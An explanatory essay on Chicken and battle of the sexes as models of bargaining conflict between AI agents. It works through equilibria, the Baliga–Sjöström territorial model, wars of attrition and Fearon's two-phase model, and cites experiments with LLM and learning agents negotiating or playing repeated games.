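# Chicken and battle of the sexes as models of distributional conflict between AI systems

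## The two games and the problem they are meant to represent

Chicken and battle of the sexes are two games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Researchers who worry about conflict between AI systems use them to model distributional conflict, which is a disagreement over how to divide a gain that all parties would rather share than lose. Each game has two players with two options each, so a person can solve it on paper and a learning agent can play it many thousands of times with little computation. Political scientists used games this small to model crises between states long before anyone applied them to AI, and they had already argued over how much such models leave out.

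### Two agents and one gain

The sale of a used bicycle illustrates the problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a one-week trial, copies of the company's language model Claude bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who could not intervene once the haggling had begun. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with different models behind the agents. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5, the more capable model, sold a broken folding bike for $65. In another, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Since the agents made a deal both times, the seller and the buyer presumably each preferred either price to no sale. The choice between the two prices then only determines which of them gets the $27 difference. But if the seller's agent had refused to go below $65 and the buyer's agent had refused to go above $38, both people would have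 missed a trade they wanted.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of this kind in auctions between three buyers and three sellers, all copies of one language model. The agents each named a single price simultaneously and could not revise it, and a paired buyer and seller traded only if the bid was at least the asking price. When agents knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 captured 94.6% of the possible gains and copies of Grok 4.7 captured 97.4%. When every agent also knew everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. The auction still paired buyers and sellers who could have produced more than 99% of the gains, but sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so bids often fell below asking prices.

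*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) describes an even plainer case. One agent represented self-driving cars and another represented human drivers, and each claimed a share of the same road. They reached agreement once the two claims added up to no more than 1. In 330 of 1,080 negotiations, the claims still added up to more than 1 after five rounds. The experiment used a small model, Gemma3-12B, and instructed some of the agents to be aggressive, so the failure rate is poor evidence about stronger systems, but the talks failed in the same way as in the auctions.

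Game theorists call such a situation a bargaining problem. All parties prefer any of several outcomes to no agreement, but they rank those outcomes differently. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, traces this sense of the term to John Nash and Thomas Schelling and adds that the outcomes must be self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by breaking the deal once it is in place. The outcomes can divide the gain very differently. When Erdogan and colleagues had a buyer and a seller bargain with full information, one offer and one reply, sellers running on GPT-5.1 took an average of 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they responded to one.

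A party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. It is zero for a buyer and seller who walk away, but it can be nonzero in other negotiations. In the road negotiations, for example, a fallback rule divided the road in proportion to traffic, and each round of delay reduced the value of what the agents received by a tenth. After five rounds, the fallback was worth about 66% (0.9⁴) of what the agents could have shared by agreeing at once.

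### Chicken

In Chicken, each player wants to hold firm while the other yields, and both holding firm is the worst outcome. For example, two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The payoffs below come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which looks for ways to prevent destructive conflict between advanced AI systems. Each cell lists the payoff to the player who chooses the row, then the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

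| Chicken | Yield | Hold firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Hold firm** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The usual way to predict play is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, the row player holds firm and the column player yields, and in the other, the roles are reversed. In the first, the row player gets 1 and would get 0 by yielding, while the column player gets −1 and would get −10 by holding firm, so neither gains by switching. Both equilibria are also Pareto-optimal, which means that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. Both players prefer either equilibrium to a crash, but each prefers the one in which the other yields, so they face a bargaining problem with only two possible agreements.

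There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose the other player holds firm with probability *q*. Then the two options pay, on average:

- Yield: 0 × (1 − *q*) − 1 × *q* = −*q*
- Hold firm: 1 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 1 − 11*q*

A player has reason to randomise only if both options have the same expected payoff, which happens at *q* = 0.1. The game is symmetric, so each player holds firm one time in ten, and they crash with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Both yield 81% of the time, and only one yields in the remaining 18%. Each player's expected payoff is −0.1. The crash accounts for all of that loss, because the gains and losses from outcomes where only one player yields cancel out.

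The 1% depends on the crash payoff chosen for the table and is not a forecast of how often AI systems would fight. If the crash payoff is −*K* instead of −10, each player holds firm with probability 1/*K*, the crash has probability 1/*K*², and each player's expected payoff is −1/*K*. A crash ten times as bad therefore happens a hundredth as often, and both players do better on average. This is reassuring only if real players would randomise at exactly those rates, and it is hard to see why they would. Clifton points out that players can also crash because they fail to settle on the same equilibrium. If each plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both hold firm and crash.

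### Battle of the sexes

The traditional story has a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Work on AI usually calls the game Bach or Stravinsky: both players want to attend the same concert, and each prefers a different composer. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, give these payoffs:

| Battle of the sexes | Bach | Stravinsky |
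|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria. To find the mixed equilibrium, suppose the column player chooses Bach with probability *q*. The row player then expects 3*q* from Bach and 2(1 − *q*) from Stravinsky, and these are equal at *q* = 0.4. By the same calculation, the row player chooses Bach with probability 0.6, so each player chooses its favourite 60% of the time. They meet at Bach with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, meet at Stravinsky with the same probability, and miss each other 52% of the time. Each player's expected payoff is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by conceding at the outset and taking the match it likes less.

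The disagreement over composers accounts for only two percentage points of the 52% chance that the players miss each other. Stastny and colleagues compare the game with a pure coordination game in which both matches give each player a payoff of 1, so their interests don't conflict. In that game's mixed equilibrium, each player chooses between the two options with equal probability, and they miss each other 50% of the time. The conflict of interest has a larger effect on whether the players can solve the problem by talking. People who do not care which concert they attend can settle the matter in one sentence, while two people with opposite favourites can each keep naming their own however long they talk.

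Stastny and colleagues give a reason to expect AI systems to end up in this position. They imagine two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy those systems without consulting each other. Each system may have learned a workable way to reach a deal, but the two ways may be incompatible.

The two games are more alike than their stories suggest. In battle of the sexes, each player can insist on their favourite concert or give way, and they end up together exactly when one insists and the other gives way. Similarly, the drivers in Chicken avoid both a crash and a draw when one holds firm and the other swerves. If both players insist, they get their disagreement payoffs, which are −10 each in Chicken and 0 each in battle of the sexes. The games differ when both players give way. Two drivers who both swerve get a tolerable draw, but two concert-goers who both defer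 each end up alone at the other's favourite concert, which happens 16% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

### How both differ from the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about failed cooperation, represents a different problem from chicken and battle of the sexes. In Clifton's version, the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is the one obvious deal to aim for, and the difficulty is that each player gains by cheating on it.

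Fearon argues that international cooperation usually involves both problems. States must first agree on one of many possible treaties, which is a bargaining problem, and then enforce it, which resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his view, scholars who used the prisoner's dilemma to model bargaining had modelled only the enforcement stage. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes the corresponding point about battle of the sexes, that once the players agree on a concert, no one needs to enforce the agreement, because anyone who deviates also loses.

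Chicken is a slightly less clean case, because its one-sided outcomes are self-enforcing but its even-handed one is not. A driver who is sure the other will swerve gets 1 by driving on and 0 by swerving. Perhaps for this reason, Clifton lists Chicken among the social dilemmas, alongside the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs don't fit that label well. One of his conditions for a social dilemma is that mutual cooperation should beat a random draw between the two one-sided outcomes, but in his Chicken table both average zero. Every outcome except a crash has the same total payoff, so the table, taken literally, describes a conflict only over how to divide that total, with a disastrous result if neither driver gives in.

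### From nuclear crises to AI systems

According to O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell compared the arms race to the teenage dare of chicken in 1957. Strategists took up the metaphor, among them Schelling, whose account of brinkmanship (deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side yields) is still associated with the game. Anatol Rapoport, a peace activist like Russell, did not represent chicken as a two-by-two table until 1965. O'Neill uses these dates to argue against the popular belief that game theory produced American nuclear strategy, because the main ideas of that strategy were already in place when the table appeared.

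Political scientists then used the table to study international crises. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article on prisoner's dilemma and Chicken models began as the first working paper of a research project on these crises that also involved Paul Diesing. The project's archive, *The Deterrence Project*, includes thirteen in-depth case studies. In a 1977 book, Snyder and Diesing argued that governments bargain differently in different crises because the crises have the structures of different two-by-two games.

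Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains that a conflict takes the form of Chicken when a breakdown would be so harmful that both sides rank it last. Each side must then convince the other that it will stand firm, and that only the other can prevent disaster by backing down. Jervis noted that threatening to end a valuable partnership can provide the same leverage as threatening war. Charles de Gaulle, for example, got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners did not want to lose. Chicken is therefore relevant to commercial agents as well as armed ones.

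Battle of the sexes was used less often. Writing about global communications in 1991, Stephen Krasner argued that problems of its type were more common between states than problems of cheating. Fearon notes that Krasner nonetheless grouped Chicken with the prisoner's dilemma, while most game theorists see it as a coordination game with conflicting interests. Fearon's explanation is that the two games are such "minimal models" of bargaining that his colleagues often did not recognise them as bargaining models.

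Clifton's 2020 agenda applied this literature to AI, citing Snyder and Jervis. Clifton used Chicken to show how a crash can follow from reasonable play, and to introduce commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other can. Torges applied battle of the sexes to AI systems that divide territory or the resources of space, and Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents on a repeated version of it. None of them treated these small games as complete models. Clifton wrote in the agenda that such games do not adequately model many interactions, because states on the edge of war have secrets, negotiate for long periods and watch each other as they negotiate.

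### The rival models and the four complaints

Three other models of bargaining compete with the two games:

- In the Nash demand game, both parties name a share at the same time, and each gets its demand if the demands fit within the total; otherwise neither gets anything.
- In the ultimatum game, one party proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing.
- In the war of attrition, both parties pay a cost for as long as they hold out, and the first to quit takes the worse deal.

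Each of them supplies something that critics find missing from Chicken and battle of the sexes. One complaint is that the games fix the possible splits. Their tables allow only two settlements, one favouring each player, whereas the bicycle could have sold at any price from $38 to $65. Another is that the games have no private information. Both players can see the whole table, but an agent buying a bicycle doesn't know the lowest price the seller would take, and the seller's agent has an incentive to exaggerate it.

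The games also leave out irreversible commitment. The players choose once, at the same moment, and neither can bind itself beforehand, although the most famous move in Chicken is to throw the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. The last complaint is that the players are in symmetric positions and meet only once, so tossing a coin for the better deal looks fair to both. Two companies' negotiating systems would seldom stand to lose the same amount from a breakdown, and they would probably meet again soon.

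## The case for the two games: a full bargaining problem can reduce to two options

Defenders of Chicken and battle of the sexes can accept that real negotiations have many possible outcomes and still argue that the games keep the features that make bargaining fail. They can also argue that at least one much richer model reduces to a two-by-two game once its players choose sensibly. People who train learning agents have practical reasons to prefer small games too.

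### The minimum a bargaining problem needs

A bargaining problem needs at least two stable deals, parties who rank those deals in opposite orders, and a worse outcome if they fail to settle. A game with two players and two options each can have all three features. Chicken and battle of the sexes both do, with very little else.

Fearon called the two games minimal models partly as a complaint, but their simplicity is useful in an experiment. In battle of the sexes, neither player can gain by deviating once they have coordinated, so if two trained agents keep failing to coordinate, the temptation to cheat can't be the reason. Stastny and colleagues also built a richer environment, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and can cheat as well as disagree about what is fair. There, one of their learning algorithms mistook some moves that served a different but impartial idea of fairness for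 cheating, and punished them. A researcher who saw only the grid game would have had trouble telling whether the agents' problem was cheating or a disagreement about fairness.

Other games meet these requirements too. Fearon notes that almost any game with mixed motives has many stable outcomes if the players repeat it forever, and so counts as a bargaining problem in the most basic sense. This includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but he finds it hard to interpret its moves as a bargaining process. In Chicken and battle of the sexes, the players disagree over terms even in a single round.

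This argument shows only that the games have the right features, not that what they leave out is unimportant. Fearon himself thinks that no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. A more convincing argument would start with a game in which the parties can demand any share, then derive the two options from it.

### From any share to two options

The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, do this. Their two players dispute a territory that they can divide in any proportion. In the simplest version, the players are equally strong and each starts with half. The game then goes as follows:

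1. Each player either makes no claim or claims some share larger than half, without knowing what the other is doing. A claim costs the player *c* and is irrevocable, like an order to an army that nobody can call back.
2. If neither player makes a claim, both keep their halves.
3. If only one does, the other sees the claim and either concedes, which gives the claimant the share it asked for, or resists, which starts a conflict.
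4. If both do, they have made incompatible commitments and a conflict starts at once.

A conflict is a lottery in which the winner takes the whole territory, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by *φ*. If both sides made claims simultaneously, each wins with probability ½. If only one did, it wins with probability *w*, which is above ½ if moving first is an advantage.

One case Baliga and Sjöström have in mind is the Soviet occupation of Eastern Europe after the Second World War, which the West conceded. Another is the border dispute between China and India, in which both countries pushed forces into largely empty mountains in 1958 and 1959. Neither government wanted a war, but neither could back down, and they fought one in 1962.

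To solve the game, start with the player who faces a lone claim. Let *u*(*x*) be the value a player puts on holding a share *x*, and suppose that each extra piece of territory is worth less than the one before. If the player resists, it loses everything with probability *w*, wins everything otherwise, and pays for the fight in either case. Let *η* be the share that is worth exactly as much as this gamble:

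*u*(*η*) = *w* × *u*(0) + (1 − *w*) × *u*(1) − *φ*

The player will concede to any claim that leaves it with at least *η*. If the player would rather give up everything than fight, *η* is zero.

The largest claim that succeeds is therefore 1 − *η*, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that a player who makes a claim should always make this one. The size of a claim matters only when the other side has made none, because two claims lead to conflict whatever their size. When the other side has made no claim, a smaller claim gives up territory for nothing, and a larger one starts a fight. Fighting leaves the claimant worse off than claiming 1 − *η*, since its opponent gets the same value from fighting as from keeping *η* and the claimant therefore bears all of the waste.

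Each player is left with two sensible options, which are to claim 1 − *η* or to claim nothing. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

| | Other claims nothing | Other claims 1 − *η* |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim nothing** | *u*(½) | *u*(*η*) |
| **Claim 1 − *η*** | *u*(1 − *η*) − *c* | ½*u*(0) + ½*u*(1) − *φ* − *c* |

This table resembles Chicken if a player has more reason to yield when they expect the other side to make a claim. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is always the case when conflict is harmful enough, specifically when *φ* is greater than *u*(½) − ½*u*(0) − ½*u*(1). That expression is how much better it is to keep half the territory for certain than to toss a coin for all of it.

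If conflict is less harmful than that, the answer depends on the first-mover advantage. With a small advantage or none, the game still works like Chicken. With a large one, it resembles a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter will help catch a stag only if the other does too, and otherwise hunts a hare alone. Each side keeps the peace if it expects the other to, but makes a claim if it expects the other to make one, because waiting would leave it facing a strong first mover. The stag hunt case depends on territory having diminishing value, so that losing one's own half hurts more than gaining the other half helps. If the players instead care so much about having all of it that they would gamble for it, Baliga and Sjöström find that only the Chicken-like case remains.

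### A worked example

Baliga and Sjöström give an example in which a player values each unit of its own half at 1.5 and each unit of the other half at 0.5. Relative to the starting position, losing everything has a payoff of −0.75 and winning everything has a payoff of 0.25. There is no first-mover advantage, and a conflict lowers each side's payoff by 0.5.

A player who resists a lone claim expects the average of −0.75 and 0.25, which is −0.25, minus the 0.5 for fighting. This comes to −0.75, exactly what it would get by surrendering everything. So *η* is zero, and the best claim is the whole territory. If making a claim costs each player 0.1, the payoffs are:

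| | Claim nothing | Claim everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim nothing** | 0, 0 | −0.75, 0.15 |
| **Claim everything** | 0.15, −0.75 | −0.85, −0.85 |

The players rank the four outcomes as they do in Clifton's Chicken table. But in the model neither player knows the other's *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the other player makes a claim with probability *p*. If it does, making a claim too only adds the cost *c*, because fighting and surrendering are otherwise equally bad. If it doesn't, making a claim gains 0.25 − *c*. The average gain is 0.25(1 − *p*) − *c*, so a player makes a claim when its *c* is below 0.25(1 − *p*). Since *c* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, this threshold is also the probability that a player makes a claim. So *p* = 0.25(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.2, and the chance of conflict is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

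The same formulas give the results for other costs of conflict:

| Cost of conflict to each side | Best claim | Chance that each player makes a claim | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% of the territory | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 14.3% | 2.0% |

Conflict becomes more than twice as likely when the damage from it rises from 0.2 to 0.5. At 0.2, a player would rather fight than keep less than a fifth of the territory, so a claimant can get only 80%. At 0.5, a player would give up everything rather than fight, which makes a claim more tempting. Once a claim covers the whole territory it can't grow, so more damage only makes players more careful. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that when the players start out equal, the chance of conflict rises with the damage until a player would surrender everything to avoid a fight, and then falls.

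Scholars of nuclear strategy call a version of this the stability-instability paradox. Baliga and Sjöström suggest it may explain why the Cold War had so many provocations and proxy wars. Khrushchev, for example, helped the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently because he was convinced the United States would back down rather than risk a major war.

The result is less comforting than the mixed equilibrium of Clifton's table, in which a crash ten times as bad happens a hundredth as often. Even in the range where greater caution outweighs the greater damage, it does so only slightly in this example. When the damage from conflict rises from 0.5 to 1.0, conflict happens about half as often, so the expected loss hardly changes.

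The same values for territory can also produce a stag hunt. Suppose conflict itself lowers a player's payoff by only 0.1 and a lone claimant wins 80% of the time. The best claim is then about 93% of the territory. A player whose *c* is 0.25 would lose 0.03 by making a claim against a peaceful neighbour, so it prefers not to. But if it expects the neighbour to make a claim, it does better to make one too, because it would lose 0.60 in the conflict and 0.65 by waiting.

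### Private costs and calculated payoffs

Baliga and Sjöström's model includes the private information that critics say Chicken lacks. Each player's cost of making a claim is known only to that player. This cost can include money, sanctions and lost goodwill, and it can be negative if a leader gains at home by looking tough. In the Chicken-like case, the lecture slides *Mutual Fear and Conflict* (Baliga, 2023) call players with middling costs "opportunists". They make a claim if they expect the other side not to, and hold back if they expect it to. Players with very low costs always make a claim, and players with very high costs never do.

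The private costs also settle who backs down. Ordinary Chicken has several equilibria and gives no reason to expect one over another. Baliga and Sjöström prove that their game has exactly one if each player is uncertain enough about the other's cost. An opportunist whose cost is almost too high for a claim to be worthwhile holds back, because the other side might always make a claim. This makes it safer for opportunists with lower costs to go ahead, which gives more of the cautious ones a reason to hold back, and so on until the choice is settled for every possible cost. Each player acts on its own cost, and its behaviour looks random only to an opponent who can't see that cost. Nobody has to randomise with exactly the right probabilities, which was the implausible part of the mixed equilibrium. If everyone knows one player's cost, there can again be several equilibria.

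The other thing the model adds is a source for the payoffs. Fearon objected that scholars who matched international disputes to two-by-two games got no help from the theory in deciding how the states ranked the outcomes, so that most of the real argument went into choosing the table. Baliga and Sjöström calculate their table from the cost of fighting, the odds of winning, the starting shares and the value of territory. They can then work out what happens when any of these changes:

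- **Defence.** Suppose that one side builds a missile shield, which lowers its own cost of conflict. If that cost was already low, the shield doesn't make its owner any more likely to make a claim. But the owner will now concede less, so the other side has less to gain from a claim and makes one less often.
- **Settlements.** A side that builds on its own land may weaken its position. It now has more to lose in a war, and if conflict is cheap enough it will give up more land to avoid one.
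- **Shifts in power.** Suppose that the weaker side holds less territory, in proportion to its strength, and then becomes slightly stronger. Conflict becomes more likely. If it becomes much stronger, conflict becomes less likely again, because the other side gives way.
- **Repetition.** Baliga and Sjöström also let the players of the worked example meet twice, with the result of the first meeting as the starting point of the second. Nobody makes a claim the first time, because a player who has lost land will be more aggressive later. The 4% chance of conflict appears only at the last meeting.

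The last result is relevant to the objection that the players of Chicken meet only once. But it comes from a two-round example with an even starting split, and Baliga and Sjöström say that a strong player with a very small share might still make a claim in the first round. According to Baliga's slides, the resource can be anything divisible, not just land, and the game resembles the Nash demand game with a status quo, a charge for making demands and a different rule for what happens when demands clash.

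### Cheap experiments with known answers

Researchers who train agents have more practical reasons to like these games. For example, they know the equilibria in advance, which helps them interpret results. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models on repeated Chicken. Each of the ten training runs settled on one of the two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other drives straight. Because the roles differed from run to run, both players averaged a payoff of 2 across the runs, which could look like an even split to someone who saw only the averages.

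The mixed equilibrium is a useful benchmark in the same way. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has copies of the same model play a single round of Chicken and other games, with no history or communication. Players who choose independently at random can be expected to do as well as the mixed equilibrium. If the copies do better, they must be coordinating by reasoning alike.

The experiments also need little compute. Garcia Segura and colleagues did all their training on a single graphics processor, using a model with about two billion parameters. This makes it practical to repeat a run many times, which matters in a game with two equilibria because one run would show only one of them.

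The best practical argument for the two games is that researchers can often find out why agents failed in them. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) studied opponent shaping, a family of learning methods in which an agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what its opponent learns. In LOLA, an early method of this kind, each agent predicts its opponent's next learning step. Programmers can calculate the effect of that step exactly or approximate it. In Chicken, agents that used the approximation crashed, while agents that used the exact calculation swerved, at least when they assumed that their opponents learned in large steps. The game and the payoffs were the same, so the crash must have come from the approximation. Of the games Willi and colleagues tried, only Chicken showed this difference.

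LOLA agents can behave "arrogantly", as if they could steer an opponent's learning without having to adapt to being steered themselves. Letcher had suggested in earlier work that this happens because each agent wrongly models the other as a simple learner that does no steering. Willi and colleagues also tested this explanation by designing agents that model each other correctly, and the arrogance remained. They could prove this mathematically because they used another very small game, whose payoffs fit in one line of algebra.

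Stastny and colleagues studied agents trained with LOLA on a version of battle of the sexes with unequal stakes. Agents that had trained together always reached an efficient outcome, but different pairs had learned different ones, and agents from different pairs often failed to coordinate. Agents trained in the same way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated even with agents they had not trained with. This suggests that coordination failed in battle of the sexes because there was more than one good outcome to choose from.

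Small games have also helped to diagnose language models. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the two options in battle of the sexes. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite instead of learning to alternate. When the researchers changed the payoffs, it switched to whichever option it now preferred, so the failure was not due to the original payoffs. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as a gap between predicting what another player will do and acting on the prediction. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers tried to close this gap by asking the model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

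Later work suggests that this prompt solves only part of the problem. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) compared several methods in five repeated games, including battle of the sexes. Models that used the prediction prompt often settled into an equilibrium of the single-round game but failed to keep to a cooperative pattern spelled out in their instructions. Agents that first inferred their opponent's strategy and then compared plans for the rounds ahead kept to the pattern almost every time. The failure therefore probably comes from short-sighted reasoning, which would be hard to isolate as the cause in a long negotiation in ordinary language.

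All these advantages would exist even if the games were poor models of bargaining, so they are good reasons to begin with Chicken and battle of the sexes, but not to assume that the findings carry over to larger problems. Garcia Segura and colleagues make the same point about their own experiments, in which the agents could choose only between fixed moves and could not talk.

### What the reduction requires

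Baliga and Sjöström's argument gives a better reason to expect bargaining problems to reduce to two options, but it rests on strict assumptions. Claims must be impossible to withdraw, which earlier models by Crawford and by Ellingsen and Miettinen do not assume. A claimant must also know exactly how much the other side would concede. In the model, the cost of making a claim is private information, but both sides know the cost of conflict and the value of territory. As a result, nobody resists a lone claim, and conflict occurs only when both sides make claims at once. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that this would change if the cost of conflict were private too. A claimant would then have to guess how much to ask for, and a lone claim would be riskier.

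Above all, the size of the claim has to adjust when conditions change. In the worked example, raising the cost of conflict from 0.2 to 0.5 raised the best claim from 80% of the territory to 100%, and the chance of conflict from 1.7% to 4.0%. If the claim instead stays at 80%, the higher cost changes only the payoffs when both players make a claim. Each player then makes a claim 10.3% of the time, and the chance of conflict falls to 1.1%. An experimenter who trains agents on a fixed Chicken table and makes the crash worse to study higher stakes is running this second version, in which the chance of conflict falls when it should rise.

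## The case against: bargaining takes time and each side hides its limits

A fixed table also leaves out the bargaining between the first demand and the settlement, which is the core of Fearon's objection to two-by-two games. He grants that Chicken and battle of the sexes capture the basic problem. But a real treaty can take many forms, and the parties reach it over time, by trading offers or by holding out until someone gives way. Neither side knows the worst terms the other would accept, so each can bluff.

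Fearon's alternative keeps two possible deals and adds time and private information. He admits that the two-deal assumption is probably his most restrictive one, but argues that new offers can take a lot of work because a government may have to win over its own ministries and interest groups first. He has in mind disputes like the one in 1993, when the United States and France each refused to back down over a trade concession. He and the defenders of Chicken therefore disagree more about whether a model must include time than about the number of deals.

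### The price of waiting

In a war of attrition, the side that quits first takes the worse deal. Suppose that the better deal is worth *v* more than the worse one, that delay costs each side *c* per unit of time, and that both sides know these figures. In a set of lecture notes, the economist Jeremy Bulow finds the equilibrium by asking when a player would be indifferent between quitting now and waiting a moment longer. Call the length of that moment *dt*, and let *λ* be the rate at which the other side quits:

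- Waiting costs *c* × *dt*.
- Waiting wins *v* if the other side quits in that moment, so it gains *v* × *λ* × *dt* on average.

Holding out and quitting are equally good for a side when its opponent quits at rate *λ* = *c*/*v*, where *c* is what each side loses per unit of time and *v* is the value of the prize. Both sides quit at this rate, so the dispute ends at a rate of 2*c*/*v* and lasts *v*/(2*c*) on average. Together the two sides lose 2*c* per unit of time, so their combined expected loss is 2*c* × *v*/(2*c*) = *v*, the full value of the prize.

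Suppose two agents have 100 to share, and the only possible deals are 60/40 in favour of one or the other. Each agent gets 20 more from the deal that favours it. If each loses 2 for every day of delay, each gives in at a rate of 0.1 a day. On average, the dispute lasts five days and the agents lose 20 in total. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects a share of 50 minus 10 for the delay, which leaves 40, the same as it would get by giving in at once.

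Some disputes last much longer than average. About 14% last more than ten days, by which time the agents have lost 40 between them. In 0.7% of disputes, they lose more than the whole 100.

In the war of attrition, doubling the daily loss to 4 halves the average length of the dispute, so the expected total loss stays at 20. But in Clifton's Chicken table, making the crash ten times as bad cuts the players' average loss to a tenth. Someone who studied only that table might wrongly expect higher stakes to protect the players in a war of attrition too.

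Each day of the dispute is itself a small game of Chicken. Suppose the agents decide once a day, and toss a coin for the better deal if both concede on the same day. The payoffs are then roughly:

| One day of the dispute | Concede | Hold out |
|---|---|---|
| **Concede** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Hold out** | 60, 40 | 39, 39 |

If both hold out, each loses 2 and faces the same choice tomorrow, which is worth about 41. The worst outcome is therefore only one more day of waiting, and its payoff depends on how the agents expect to play from then on. In one-shot Chicken, the researcher has to fix that payoff in advance. The table then shows conflict as a rare disaster, whereas in the war of attrition the agents nearly always agree eventually but lose value while they wait.

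Biology offers some support for this equilibrium, since the war of attrition began as a model of animals competing for a resource. The lecture notes *Evolution and the Theory of Games* prove that the same random quitting rule is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare mutants cannot invade once a population has adopted it. So the players need not have calculated the quitting rate themselves. Here too, the average contestant gains nothing by competing.

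The calculation is a weak prediction, though, because the game also has equilibria in which one side gives in immediately and nobody loses anything. The random equilibrium has the odd result that the agent with more to gain gives up faster. If the better deal is worth 20 more to one agent and 10 more to the other, and delay costs each 2 a day, Bulow's formula has the first agent quitting at a rate of 0.2 a day and the second at 0.1. The random equilibrium may not be robust either. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let the cost of fighting vary randomly and gave the players different payoffs for quitting. However small these changes were, only equilibria without randomising remained. The model therefore gives no firm reason to expect losses when both sides know everything, though it shows how large they could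 be.

### A longer future makes deals firmer and bargaining harder

Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, a war of attrition, two states hold out for different deals until one concedes. In the second, they carry out the deal in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can gain for a while by cheating before the other notices. If either cheats, cooperation ends for good.

A deal is more likely to survive the second phase when the states care more about the future, because cheating brings a quick gain and then a permanent loss. Better monitoring also helps, because it shortens the time for which a cheat can profit. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce, since the state with the worse terms has less to lose, but a state that would suffer badly without any deal will put up with worse terms. This fits the standard view that cooperation is easier when the parties expect to deal with each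 other for a long time.

In the first phase, however, patience delays agreement. If the better deal is worth *x* in each period and the worse one *y*, and the states discount the future at rate *r*, the better deal is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r* more in total. As *r* falls, this difference grows and conceding tomorrow becomes almost as good as conceding today, so both states hold out for longer.

In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal's gain over no deal is 20% larger than the worse deal's, and the states discount the future by 10% a year. They agree within a year 63% of the time, and the average delay is one year. If they discounted by only 5%, his formula would give an average delay of two years and a 39% chance of agreement within the first year.

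More patient states wait longer in this equilibrium, but they lose the same share of the deal's value because they also mind waiting less. Whatever the discount rate, each state expects exactly what it would get by taking the worse deal at once. The longer delay would matter more to outsiders waiting for the deal's benefits.

The same reasoning applies to deals with an end date. Central banks that need to rescue a currency this month would benefit only briefly from better terms, so they should settle quickly. Governments writing trade rules for the next few decades have more reason to hold out.

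Fearon also uses the model to explain why cheating seems to trouble negotiators so little. States that expect every possible deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so scholars mostly see serious negotiations where enforcement looked feasible. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for example, found little evidence that fear of cheating held back the 1978 Bonn economic summit. A researcher who looked only at such talks would overestimate how often the division of the gain is the main obstacle. The same bias would affect a study of only the negotiations that AI agents chose to enter.

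### Holding out as a signal

Private information gives the parties a better reason to wait. In a second version of Fearon's model, each state knows what delay costs it but not what it costs the other. The costs are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 per period, and winning is worth 1 per period. In equilibrium, a state with cost *c* holds out until time

*t*(*c*) = (1/*r*) × ln(*c* / (2(*c* − 1)))

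With a discount rate of 10% a year, this gives:

| Cost of delay | How long the state holds out |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 years |
| 1.5 | 4.1 years |
| 1.2 | 11.0 years |
| 1.1 | 17.0 years |

The state with the lower cost of delay always wins, so the odd result from the complete-information game disappears. Each state also learns about the other's cost from how long it holds out. If the other side is still holding out after 4.1 years, its cost must be below 1.5. Holding out is more convincing than announcing a low cost. Any state would like its opponent to believe such an announcement, but a state with a high cost would not be willing to hold out for as long.

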